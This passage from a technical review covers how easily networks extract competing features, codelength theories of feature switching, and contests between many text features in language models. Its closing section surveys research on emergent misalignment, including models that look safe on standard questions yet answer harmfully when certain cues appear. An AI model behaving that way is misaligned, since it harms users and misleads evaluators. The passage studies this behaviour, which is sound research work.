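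In a further experiment, GPT-2 had to produce toxic or non-toxic text, and the same features had different ratios. The ratio for the pair with the dash as the intended feature fell from 5.64 to 3.42, and the ratio for the rating pair fell from 0.57 to 0.45. Codelengths can therefore change with the surrounding text even when the model and the features stay the same.

### Predicting when a network switches features

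Ranking pairs by relative extractability predicts which ones will need more counterevidence, but not how much. Marty and colleagues propose a theory that gives a number. They treat a trained network as if it had chosen the rule that describes the training labels in the fewest bits:

total cost = L + N · e.

L is the codelength of the rule itself, estimated from the extra loss a network incurs while learning it. N is the number of training examples, and e is the number of extra bits per example needed to encode the labels with this rule instead of the true probabilities. A rule that predicts the labels as well as possible has e = 0.

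Suppose the proxy has a codelength of 200 bits and costs 0.05 excess bits per example, while the intended rule has a codelength of 1,000 bits and no excess:

| Training examples | Cost of the proxy | Cost of the intended rule | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 + 50 = 250 | 1,000 | Proxy |
| 16,000 | 200 + 800 = 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
| 50,000 | 200 + 2,500 = 2,700 | 1,000 | Intended |

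The network should follow the proxy with fewer than 16,000 examples and the intended rule with more. In general, the costs are equal at

N* = (L_t − L_s) / (e_s − e_t).

The switch comes later if the intended rule is more complex, and sooner if the proxy makes more mistakes.

Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5, and it could use the digit's shape or its colour. In one version, shape always gave the right answer and colour was right 75 percent of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had many.

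In another version, the proxy was harder to learn than the intended feature, shape. Shape gave the right answer only 85 percent of the time. Colour was useless by itself because its meaning varied between images, but a pattern in the last column of pixels showed which meaning applied. Colour and pattern together therefore always gave the right answer, but the network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. It relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and switched to colour and pattern when given more. More data can therefore make a network switch from the intended feature to a complex proxy if the proxy is more predictive.

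To predict the switch points, the researchers measured each feature's codelength on a dataset in which they had randomly shuffled all the other features. To find the actual switch points, they trained networks on datasets of many sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. They counted a network as having switched once shuffling the new feature reduced accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Across versions with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns, the correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which the correlation alone doesn't show, because it could be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor.

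The theory was less accurate about how networks switch from one feature to the other. It predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed gradually and used both features for a time. Marty and colleagues attribute the mismatch to limiting their analysis to rules that use completely separate features.

The theory also gives an idea of how much counterevidence a model should need in experiments like those of Lovering and colleagues. If p is the counterevidence rate, a share P = (1 + p)/2 of the examples contain the proxy, and a rule that uses only the proxy has an excess cost of

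e_s = P · H(p/P),

where H(q) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability q. With 2,000 examples, an intended rule that is 100 bits longer than the proxy would win once p exceeded about 0.65 percent, or 13 examples. If it were 400 bits longer, this would take about 3.9 percent.

These predictions depend on the difference between the codelengths, not on their ratio. A 100-bit proxy and a 200-bit intended rule have the same ratio as a 400-bit proxy and an 800-bit rule, but the theory predicts that the longer pair needs six times as much counterevidence. The grammar datasets don't show which measure is better, since the correlations for the ratio and the difference were almost the same. The choice of measure matters for deciding how close a match has to be, but not for a perfectly matched pair, which has a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0.

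### What the theory implies for ambiguous training

In ambiguous training, both features always agree with the label, so neither rule has any excess cost. The total costs are then just L_s and L_t, and the number of examples drops out. The shorter rule wins however much data the network receives. Suppose the intended rule is always right and 800 bits longer than the proxy, as in the example above:

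| How often the proxy is right | Excess bits per example | Examples before the intended rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.469 | 1,700 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 9,900 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 70,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

If the codelengths are also equal, the totals for the two rules are the same at every N, and the theory gives no reason to expect the network to learn one rather than the other. In the earlier formula for a learner's choice, the residual preference a should then be 0.

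The claim that a network always uses the shorter rule applies to rules it has learned completely. Marty and colleagues also consider partly learned versions, which have shorter codelengths but more excess loss. When both features are perfectly predictive, the version of each rule with the lowest total of codelength and excess loss at N examples is the one learned from exactly those N examples. That total is the ordinary running codelength at N, so the rule the network is predicted to use can change if the two running codelengths cross. Of the invented features A and C from the discussion of online codelength, A has the lower running codelength at 400 examples and C at 2,000. The theory predicts that a network would use A in the first case and C in the second, even though the training is ambiguous in both. This is another reason to match the running codelengths at every sample size.

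The theory also doesn't specify how reliably a network chooses the shorter of two rules of nearly equal length. Taken literally, it implies that the network always chooses the shorter rule, even if the difference is a single bit. In a less strict version, networks might choose each rule with a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the rule's codelength. A difference of 10 bits, or 2 percent of a 500-bit codelength, would still make the odds about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the shorter rule. The gradual switches that Marty and colleagues observed suggest that real networks are less sensitive to small differences than this.

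The correlation of 0.976 comes from cases where one feature was more predictive, since otherwise there would have been no switch to observe. It therefore isn't direct evidence for any of these predictions. A theory could accurately predict when better predictions outweigh complexity and still be wrong about how networks choose between equally predictive features.

### Cases where extractability and behaviour differ

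A study of search systems may look like a counterexample to the link between extractability and behaviour. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 dense retrievers that differed only in their random seeds. A dense retriever converts questions and documents into lists of numbers and finds the documents most similar to a question. The researchers used codelength to measure how easily a probe could extract a person's gender and occupation from each retriever's representations of biographies. Neither measure predicted how well the retrievers did on two widely used search benchmarks.

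However, gender extractability correlated strongly with performance on questions that specify a person's gender. To test whether the retrievers used this information, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed it from the representations. Scores on the gendered questions fell by 5 points, while scores on neutral questions did not change. Most questions in the benchmarks don't require knowing anyone's gender, which probably explains why there was no overall correlation.

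The study therefore doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, because it never tested which of two features a network uses when both explain the training labels. It compares one feature's extractability across networks, whereas relative extractability compares two features in the same network. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report that gender was easier to extract than occupation, and they infer from the earlier work that retrievers might use gender as a shortcut. Checking this would require a conflict test.

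They also found that the retrievers did better on questions about one gender than the other. The gap remained after they removed gender from the representations, so they conclude that it came from the questions or the documents. An experimenter who saw only that gender was easy to extract and that the results were biased might well have assumed that the first caused the second.

Extractability and behaviour differ more clearly in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), which studies versions of BERT trained to avoid shortcuts when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained for this task often answer yes when the second sentence uses only words from the first. To discourage this, researchers can train a weaker model to capture the shortcut, then concentrate the main model's training on the examples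 that the shortcut doesn't explain.

Debiasing made models rely less on the word-overlap shortcut, but it also made the shortcut easier to extract. On test sentences where word overlap gives the wrong answer, one debiased model was 74 percent accurate, compared with 39 percent for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. The codelength of word overlap was about a third shorter in the debiased model. Models that relied less on the shortcut tended to represent it more accessibly. One possible explanation is that a network has to detect word overlap to discount it.

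Mendelson and Belinkov's result shows that an experimenter can't infer which feature a trained model uses from which one is easier to extract. A codelength measured after training may be short because the network relies on the feature or because it has learned to correct for it. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis of Lovering and colleagues, because that hypothesis concerns extractability before fine-tuning and Mendelson and Belinkov measured it afterwards. The debiased models were also trained with an objective that specifically penalised the shortcut.

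### The pairs closest to a match

The pairs with ratios near 1 are the most relevant to a matched experiment. Some of the grammar pairs were close, including one with a ratio of about 1.01 for the LSTM with GloVe vectors. But Lovering and colleagues plot the counterevidence for these pairs without listing it pair by pair, and their test can't distinguish a model that preferred the intended feature from one that required both. The other experiments had four pairs with ratios between 0.6 and 1.4:

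| Study | Intended feature and proxy | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and colleagues | "Film" and an initial "A" | 0.65 | High reward with 1% counterevidence |
| Cruz and colleagues | The digits 1 and 2 | 1.01 | Reward above 0.9 with 10% counterevidence |
| Lovering and colleagues | The numbers 1 and 2 | 1.26 | No errors with 0.1% counterevidence |
| Cruz and colleagues | Dollar sign and hash sign | 1.33 | High reward without counterevidence |

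The pair with a ratio of 1.01 comes from an additional experiment in which Cruz and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch. The transformer received ten digits and had to produce five more. It was rewarded for an increasing sequence if the intended feature was present and for a decreasing one otherwise. For that pair, the codelengths were 213 bits for the digit 1 and 214 for the digit 2. The experiment also included pairs with ratios of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29, which partly fill the gap in the original number task. At a counterevidence rate of 10 percent, the transformer never earned a high reward in the conflict cases for the hardest pair.

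The digit pair needed about 100 times as much counterevidence as the similar pair in the supervised task, although their relative difficulty was nearly the same. This may be because learning from rewards is much harder than learning from labels, but the networks, the data and the criterion for success also differed. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of counterevidence, and experimenters can compare these amounts only within one training setup.

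In the film review experiment, counterevidence stopped being needed somewhere between ratios of 0.65 and 1.33. If one formula applied to all the pairs, a/b, the residual preference divided by the sensitivity, would be between about −0.43 and 0.29. That range is consistent with no residual preference or a moderate one in either direction. The pairs also contain different kinds of features, so a preference for the proxy in one pair could cancel a preference for the intended feature in another.

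Even the ratios of 1.33 and 1.58 may overstate how mismatched those pairs are. A dollar sign and a hash sign are probably about equally easy to detect, but Cruz and colleagues measured the dollar sign on examples that always contained the hash, and the hash on examples that never contained the dollar sign. As in the number task, using different examples for the two features may have made the intended feature seem easier.

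The pairs of digits and numbers in the table each set one symbol against another. Like two parities of the same length, these pairs are useful for checking an experiment, but they can't test whether networks prefer symbols to other kinds of feature, such as patterns of repetition. Every pair that combined a symbol with a pattern of repetition was badly mismatched.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have equated the codelengths of two different kinds of feature before making them compete. Paren paired parities of equal length, but one was always more predictive than the other. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* covers far more kinds of feature, but estimates each feature's strength from the competitions themselves. There is therefore still no direct test of the theory's prediction that equal codelengths leave no preference between kinds of feature.

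## Contests between many features in language models

The Redwood Research project that trained a model to separate Spanish code from English prose ran the same kind of contest between pairs of 37 text features. Some are surface features, such as ALL CAPS or a planted random string, and others concern content, such as lying or giving harmful advice. For 663 of the 666 possible pairs, the researchers could produce passages for all four cells of the two-by-two table. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on the two cells of one diagonal and tested it on the other two. They also ran each contest with the correlation reversed, which in the Spanish code example means training on English code and Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests.

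The researchers compared two kinds of classifier, fine-tuned models and probes. They fine-tuned all of the model's weights so that it answered X or Y after each passage. For the probes, they left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, averaged over the passage.

### One score per feature

The result of a contest, D(A, B), is the log-odds of following feature A rather than feature B, averaged over the two conflict cells. Suppose a model follows language with log-odds of 7 on Spanish prose and 5 on English code. D(language, code) is then 6 nats, and even 3 nats would mean following language about 95 percent of the time. The researchers gave each feature a strength s and chose the strengths that best fit

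D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

These scores resemble the Elo scores that Brown and Young fitted to maze agents' choices. To test them, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths and predicted the missing result:

| Test of the scores | Probes | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| R² on held-out pairs | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Correct winner on held-out pairs | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| A beats C, when A beats B and B beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |
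| Rank correlation with other models' scores | 0.98–0.99 | 0.82–0.92 |

The chance level is 50 percent in the second and third rows. The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. If the lies in a classifier's training data also shared a style, a classifier meant to detect lying would therefore probably learn the style instead.

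The training method made little difference to which feature won. When one feature was clearly stronger, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on better and worse answers, gave the same winner as ordinary fine-tuning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared these two methods and a third, and found that the most robust method depended on the task. But it set the degree of spurious correlation at 10 or 90 percent, so its results don't show which of two perfectly predictive features each method favours.

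### Why probes and fine-tuning disagree

Probes and fine-tuning often favoured different features. The rank correlation between the feature strengths they gave was 0.63, and the correlation between their results for individual pairs was 0.52. In an earlier round with 21 features, the rankings had agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Most of the disagreement came from features added later, especially planted strings and safety-related content.

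A short calculation explains the probe's choices. Suppose feature A shifts the average activation by a vector u, and feature B shifts it by v. On the training diagonal the features occur together, so the two classes differ by u + v, and a simple linear probe points in that direction. A passage with A but not B lies at (u − v)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2.

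The probe follows whichever feature shifts the activations further. Hermann and colleagues derived a similar difference of squares in theory for amplified features. Shifts measured on passages where the other feature was balanced predicted the probe's strengths well. This result almost follows from how linear probes work, so it provides little evidence about what a network would learn if all its weights could change.

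The probe's preference also depends on how the experimenter scales the activations. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a regularized probe pays a penalty of

τ · Σ v_j²/λ_j,

where v_j is the probe's reliance on direction j after rescaling, λ_j is the variance of the activations in that direction, and τ sets the size of the penalty. Relying on a direction with a variance of 9 costs a ninth as much as relying equally on one with a variance of 1. Whitening the activations, which rescales every direction to a variance of 1 and removes correlations, eliminates this preference. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. On a language task where negation words were the shortcut, it made no significant difference, possibly because that shortcut doesn't lie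 in a high-variance direction.

Whitening could therefore reverse the outcome of a contest. Suppose A shifts the activations by 3 in a direction where they normally vary by 3, and B shifts them by 2 in a direction where they vary by 1. An ordinary probe follows A, since 3² is more than 2². After whitening, the shifts are 1 and 2, and the probe follows B. An experimenter who measures codelength with a probe would have to use the same scaling in the conflict test.

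The Redwood researchers could not determine why fine-tuning differs. One clue is that activation shifts at the prompt's final token, where the model is about to answer, predicted the fine-tuning strengths better than shifts averaged over the passage (rank correlation 0.85 versus 0.63). A random string inserted once hardly changes the average over a long passage, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to it.

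### Changing the text, the prompt or the correlation

The researchers made the losing feature more intense where they could, for example by turning a passage with one false claim into a passage of dramatic lies. This moved probes toward the losing feature by only 0.22 nats on average and changed the winner in one of 663 contests. The same change moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats on average and reversed 58 percent of the nearly tied contests. Changing a feature's intensity is a promising way to adjust its difficulty for fine-tuning, but an experimenter who checked the adjustment with a frozen probe might see almost no change.

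Naming a feature in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt told the model to classify passages by a feature such as how many specific figures they contained, fine-tuned models usually shifted toward relying on that feature, while probes barely changed. The instruction hardly changed how the model represented the passage, so a measure of difficulty based only on that representation would miss the effect. The matching procedure described earlier should therefore measure codelength with the same prompt as the conflict test.

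Reversing the correlation between two features also sometimes changed which one the model learned. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood. When confidence was paired with sadness, it learned confidence. Such reversals occurred for a minority of pairs, almost only in fine-tuning, and usually when the model represented the two features in related ways. How hard each feature is to learn on its own can't explain these reversals, because that difficulty is the same in both orientations. If D were +3 in one orientation and −3 in the other, the average of 0 would suggest that the model had no preference, although it had a strong one in each orientation. Experimenters should therefore test a matched pair in both orientations and report the results separately.

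About 40 percent of the fine-tuning runs on nearly tied pairs also failed, producing models that gave the same answer to almost every passage. Such a model appears to follow A in one conflict cell and B in the other, so its average log-odds are close to zero, just like those of a model with no preference. These runs may have made some pairs look nearly tied. Checking accuracy on the ambiguous cells and both conflict cells can identify the collapsed models, but replacing them takes more runs. If 40 percent of runs on a matched pair collapsed, getting 200 usable models would take about 330 runs.

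The researchers also added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature, and found that their number mattered rather than their share of the data. The theory of Marty and colleagues predicts something close to this. It predicts that 20 counterexamples add about 141 bits to the description length under the stronger rule in a dataset of 1,000 examples, and about 208 bits in one of 10,000. If the share stayed at 2 percent, counterexamples would add ten times as many bits in the larger dataset as in the smaller one.

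In a different test, the researchers added a whole conflict cell to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature. The model then classified the remaining cell correctly for 69 percent of feature pairs, but consistently failed when the features differed in strength by more than about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

### A larger model and doubts about the data

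The researchers repeated the contests involving safety-related features on Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large. These features became stronger in fine-tuning, especially harmfulness, but remained fairly weak overall. Naming them in the prompt also worked well, even for lying. The researchers didn't measure difficulty separately, so the larger model may simply find these features easier to learn.

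AI agents did most of the work in this study, and the researchers say they did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall account about an 80 percent chance of being right.

The researchers' main worry is the passages, which one language model wrote and another checked, with only spot checks by the researchers. They matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells, so length could have been a third feature that predicted the labels. Length predicted the winner only 53 percent of the time, which suggests that it didn't determine the ranking, but the passages could differ in other ways that nobody measured.

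### Equal strength is not equal difficulty

Two features with equal strength scores should split their contests evenly, but using the scores to find matched pairs would be circular, because the scores come from those contests. As with the maze agents' scores, a high score could reflect either ease of learning or a real preference.

Equal scores are just as ambiguous. In the earlier formula, a + b · ln(MDL(t)/MDL(s)), suppose b = 2 and the proxy is 7.4 times as easy, which adds 4 nats in its favour. If the network also has a residual preference of 4 nats for the intended kind of feature, the two effects cancel and the scores are equal. An experimenter who treated this pair as matched would wrongly conclude that the network had no preference between the two kinds.

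The scores are more informative if the experimenter measures difficulty outside the contests, for example by finding the codelength of each of the 37 features while the others vary freely. The experimenter can then check how well codelength predicts strength. Suppose the fit gives b = 2, and a style feature takes 200 bits while a content feature takes 800. Difficulty then accounts for a strength difference of 2 · ln(4) = 2.8 nats. If the measured difference were 6 nats, the remaining 3.2 could reflect a preference for style or something else about that pair. A consistent residual across many style and content features would be much better evidence of a general preference. This method requires only 37 codelengths rather than one per contest, but 37 features spread over several kinds is still a small sample.

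The activation shifts are already measured separately from the contests. Shifts at the final token predict the fine-tuning ranking fairly well. However, they measure how strongly the model represents a feature before training, and two features with equal shifts may take different numbers of examples to learn.

### Features in the prompt

Language models can also learn from a few labelled examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of which features models prefer in this setting. The researchers prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 examples in which two features both predicted the label, then tested them on 1,200 examples where the features disagreed.

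Both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions relied on the sentiment of a review much more than on features such as its length. They differed when the competing features were whether one sentence followed from another and whether the text came from a government document or fiction. When these features conflicted, the base model used the source of the text in 87.9 percent of cases, and the instruction-trained version did so in 28.7 percent. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words that described the source raised the instruction-trained version's figure to 95.5 percent. Descriptive labels did not help when the alternative feature was length or word overlap.

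Si and colleagues note that extending extractability to in-context learning isn't straightforward. One possible approach is to add up the bits the model needs to predict each label in the prompt from the examples before it. This would give an online codelength without retraining, but the estimate would probably be noisy with only 16 examples.

Later work suggests that a pair matched for fine-tuning might not be matched for prompting. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information through fine-tuning and in the prompt, and found that they usually generalized more flexibly from the prompt. In the Redwood project, the ranking from contests in the prompt correlated at 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning, but the small model could barely do the task. Other researchers have studied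 single features, as in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025).

A preference might also come from how reliable a feature was in earlier training. *Formality is Favored* (2024) studied what language models learn when their training texts contradict each other, and found that models favoured sources such as newspapers and scientific reports. The paper's hypothesis is that models come to prefer features of texts that agree with the rest of the training data. If so, a model could still favour one of two features that are equally easy to extract, and a matched experiment could detect that preference.

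### Narrow and general misalignment

The same question about difficulty arises for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on bad answers in one area makes it give harmful answers in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models on insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later found similar effects with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice.

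A dataset of risky financial advice fits both a narrow rule, to give bad advice about money, and a general rule, to give bad advice about everything. Only questions on other topics distinguish the two, and models fine-tuned on the dataset often follow the general rule. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as shortcut learning, in which the shortcut is a hidden factor behind the bad answers.

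Soligo and colleagues tried to explain the preference by comparing the difficulty of the two solutions. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is generally called efficient if a small change to the weights gives a low training loss, and stable if disturbing the weights raises that loss only slightly.

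Such measures avoid the circularity of the strength scores. They don't depend on how often training ends at each solution, so the narrow solution could have turned out to be more efficient. But they aren't fully independent of the preference. Ordinary training starts from the existing weights and tends to find solutions nearby, so efficiency describes much of what determines which solution training reaches. In the terms used earlier, it is probably a mediator. An experimenter also has to find a narrow solution before measuring it. If the search method is imperfect, it may miss a better narrow solution, and the comparison would then exaggerate the difference.

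Zhang and colleagues looked for other solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They found no run with meaningfully better behaviour on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier, but they note that all the runs may have ended at the same solution.

Measurements made before fine-tuning are closer to what a matched experiment needs. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers to individual questions would become, explaining 20 to 50 percent of the variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one. Across groups of questions, this value had a correlation of 0.77 to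 0.80 with the actual change up to 375 steps later.

Nadaf's result mainly shows that a model's answers to some questions are easier to shift than its answers to others. The first training step on harmless chat data pushed the model toward harmful answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. The measure also doesn't compare the narrow rule with the general one. It predicts how far the model will move toward harmful answers in general, and the comparison would need a similar measure for harmful answers confined to the training topic.

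Nadaf also tested whether the general solution might be easy because the model can change its persona without affecting its loss. Before fine-tuning, the model's loss curved about seven times as much along the persona directions as along random ones, so the persona could not change without affecting the loss. This doesn't contradict the stability that Soligo and colleagues reported, since a solution reached by fine-tuning can be stable even if the starting point is not.

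Evidence is mixed on whether models can easily learn a narrow solution. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. By contrast, the method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* removed all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code while keeping 98 percent of its performance on the training task. The two studies used different models and data, so the narrow rule may be harder to separate from the general one in some cases than in others.

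Models can also learn a narrow rule that depends on the wrong cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing harmless data into the training set can make a model appear safe on standard questions while it still gives harmful answers when the prompt contains certain cues. The harmless examples are evidence against a general rule of giving harmful answers, but they don't determine which cue the model learns to associate with those answers.

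Superficial differences between datasets can also distort these comparisons. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover from misalignment after only 40 safe examples and then to stay aligned despite further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. An experimenter comparing the difficulty of narrow and general misalignment would likewise need to match the length and style of the answers used to measure each.
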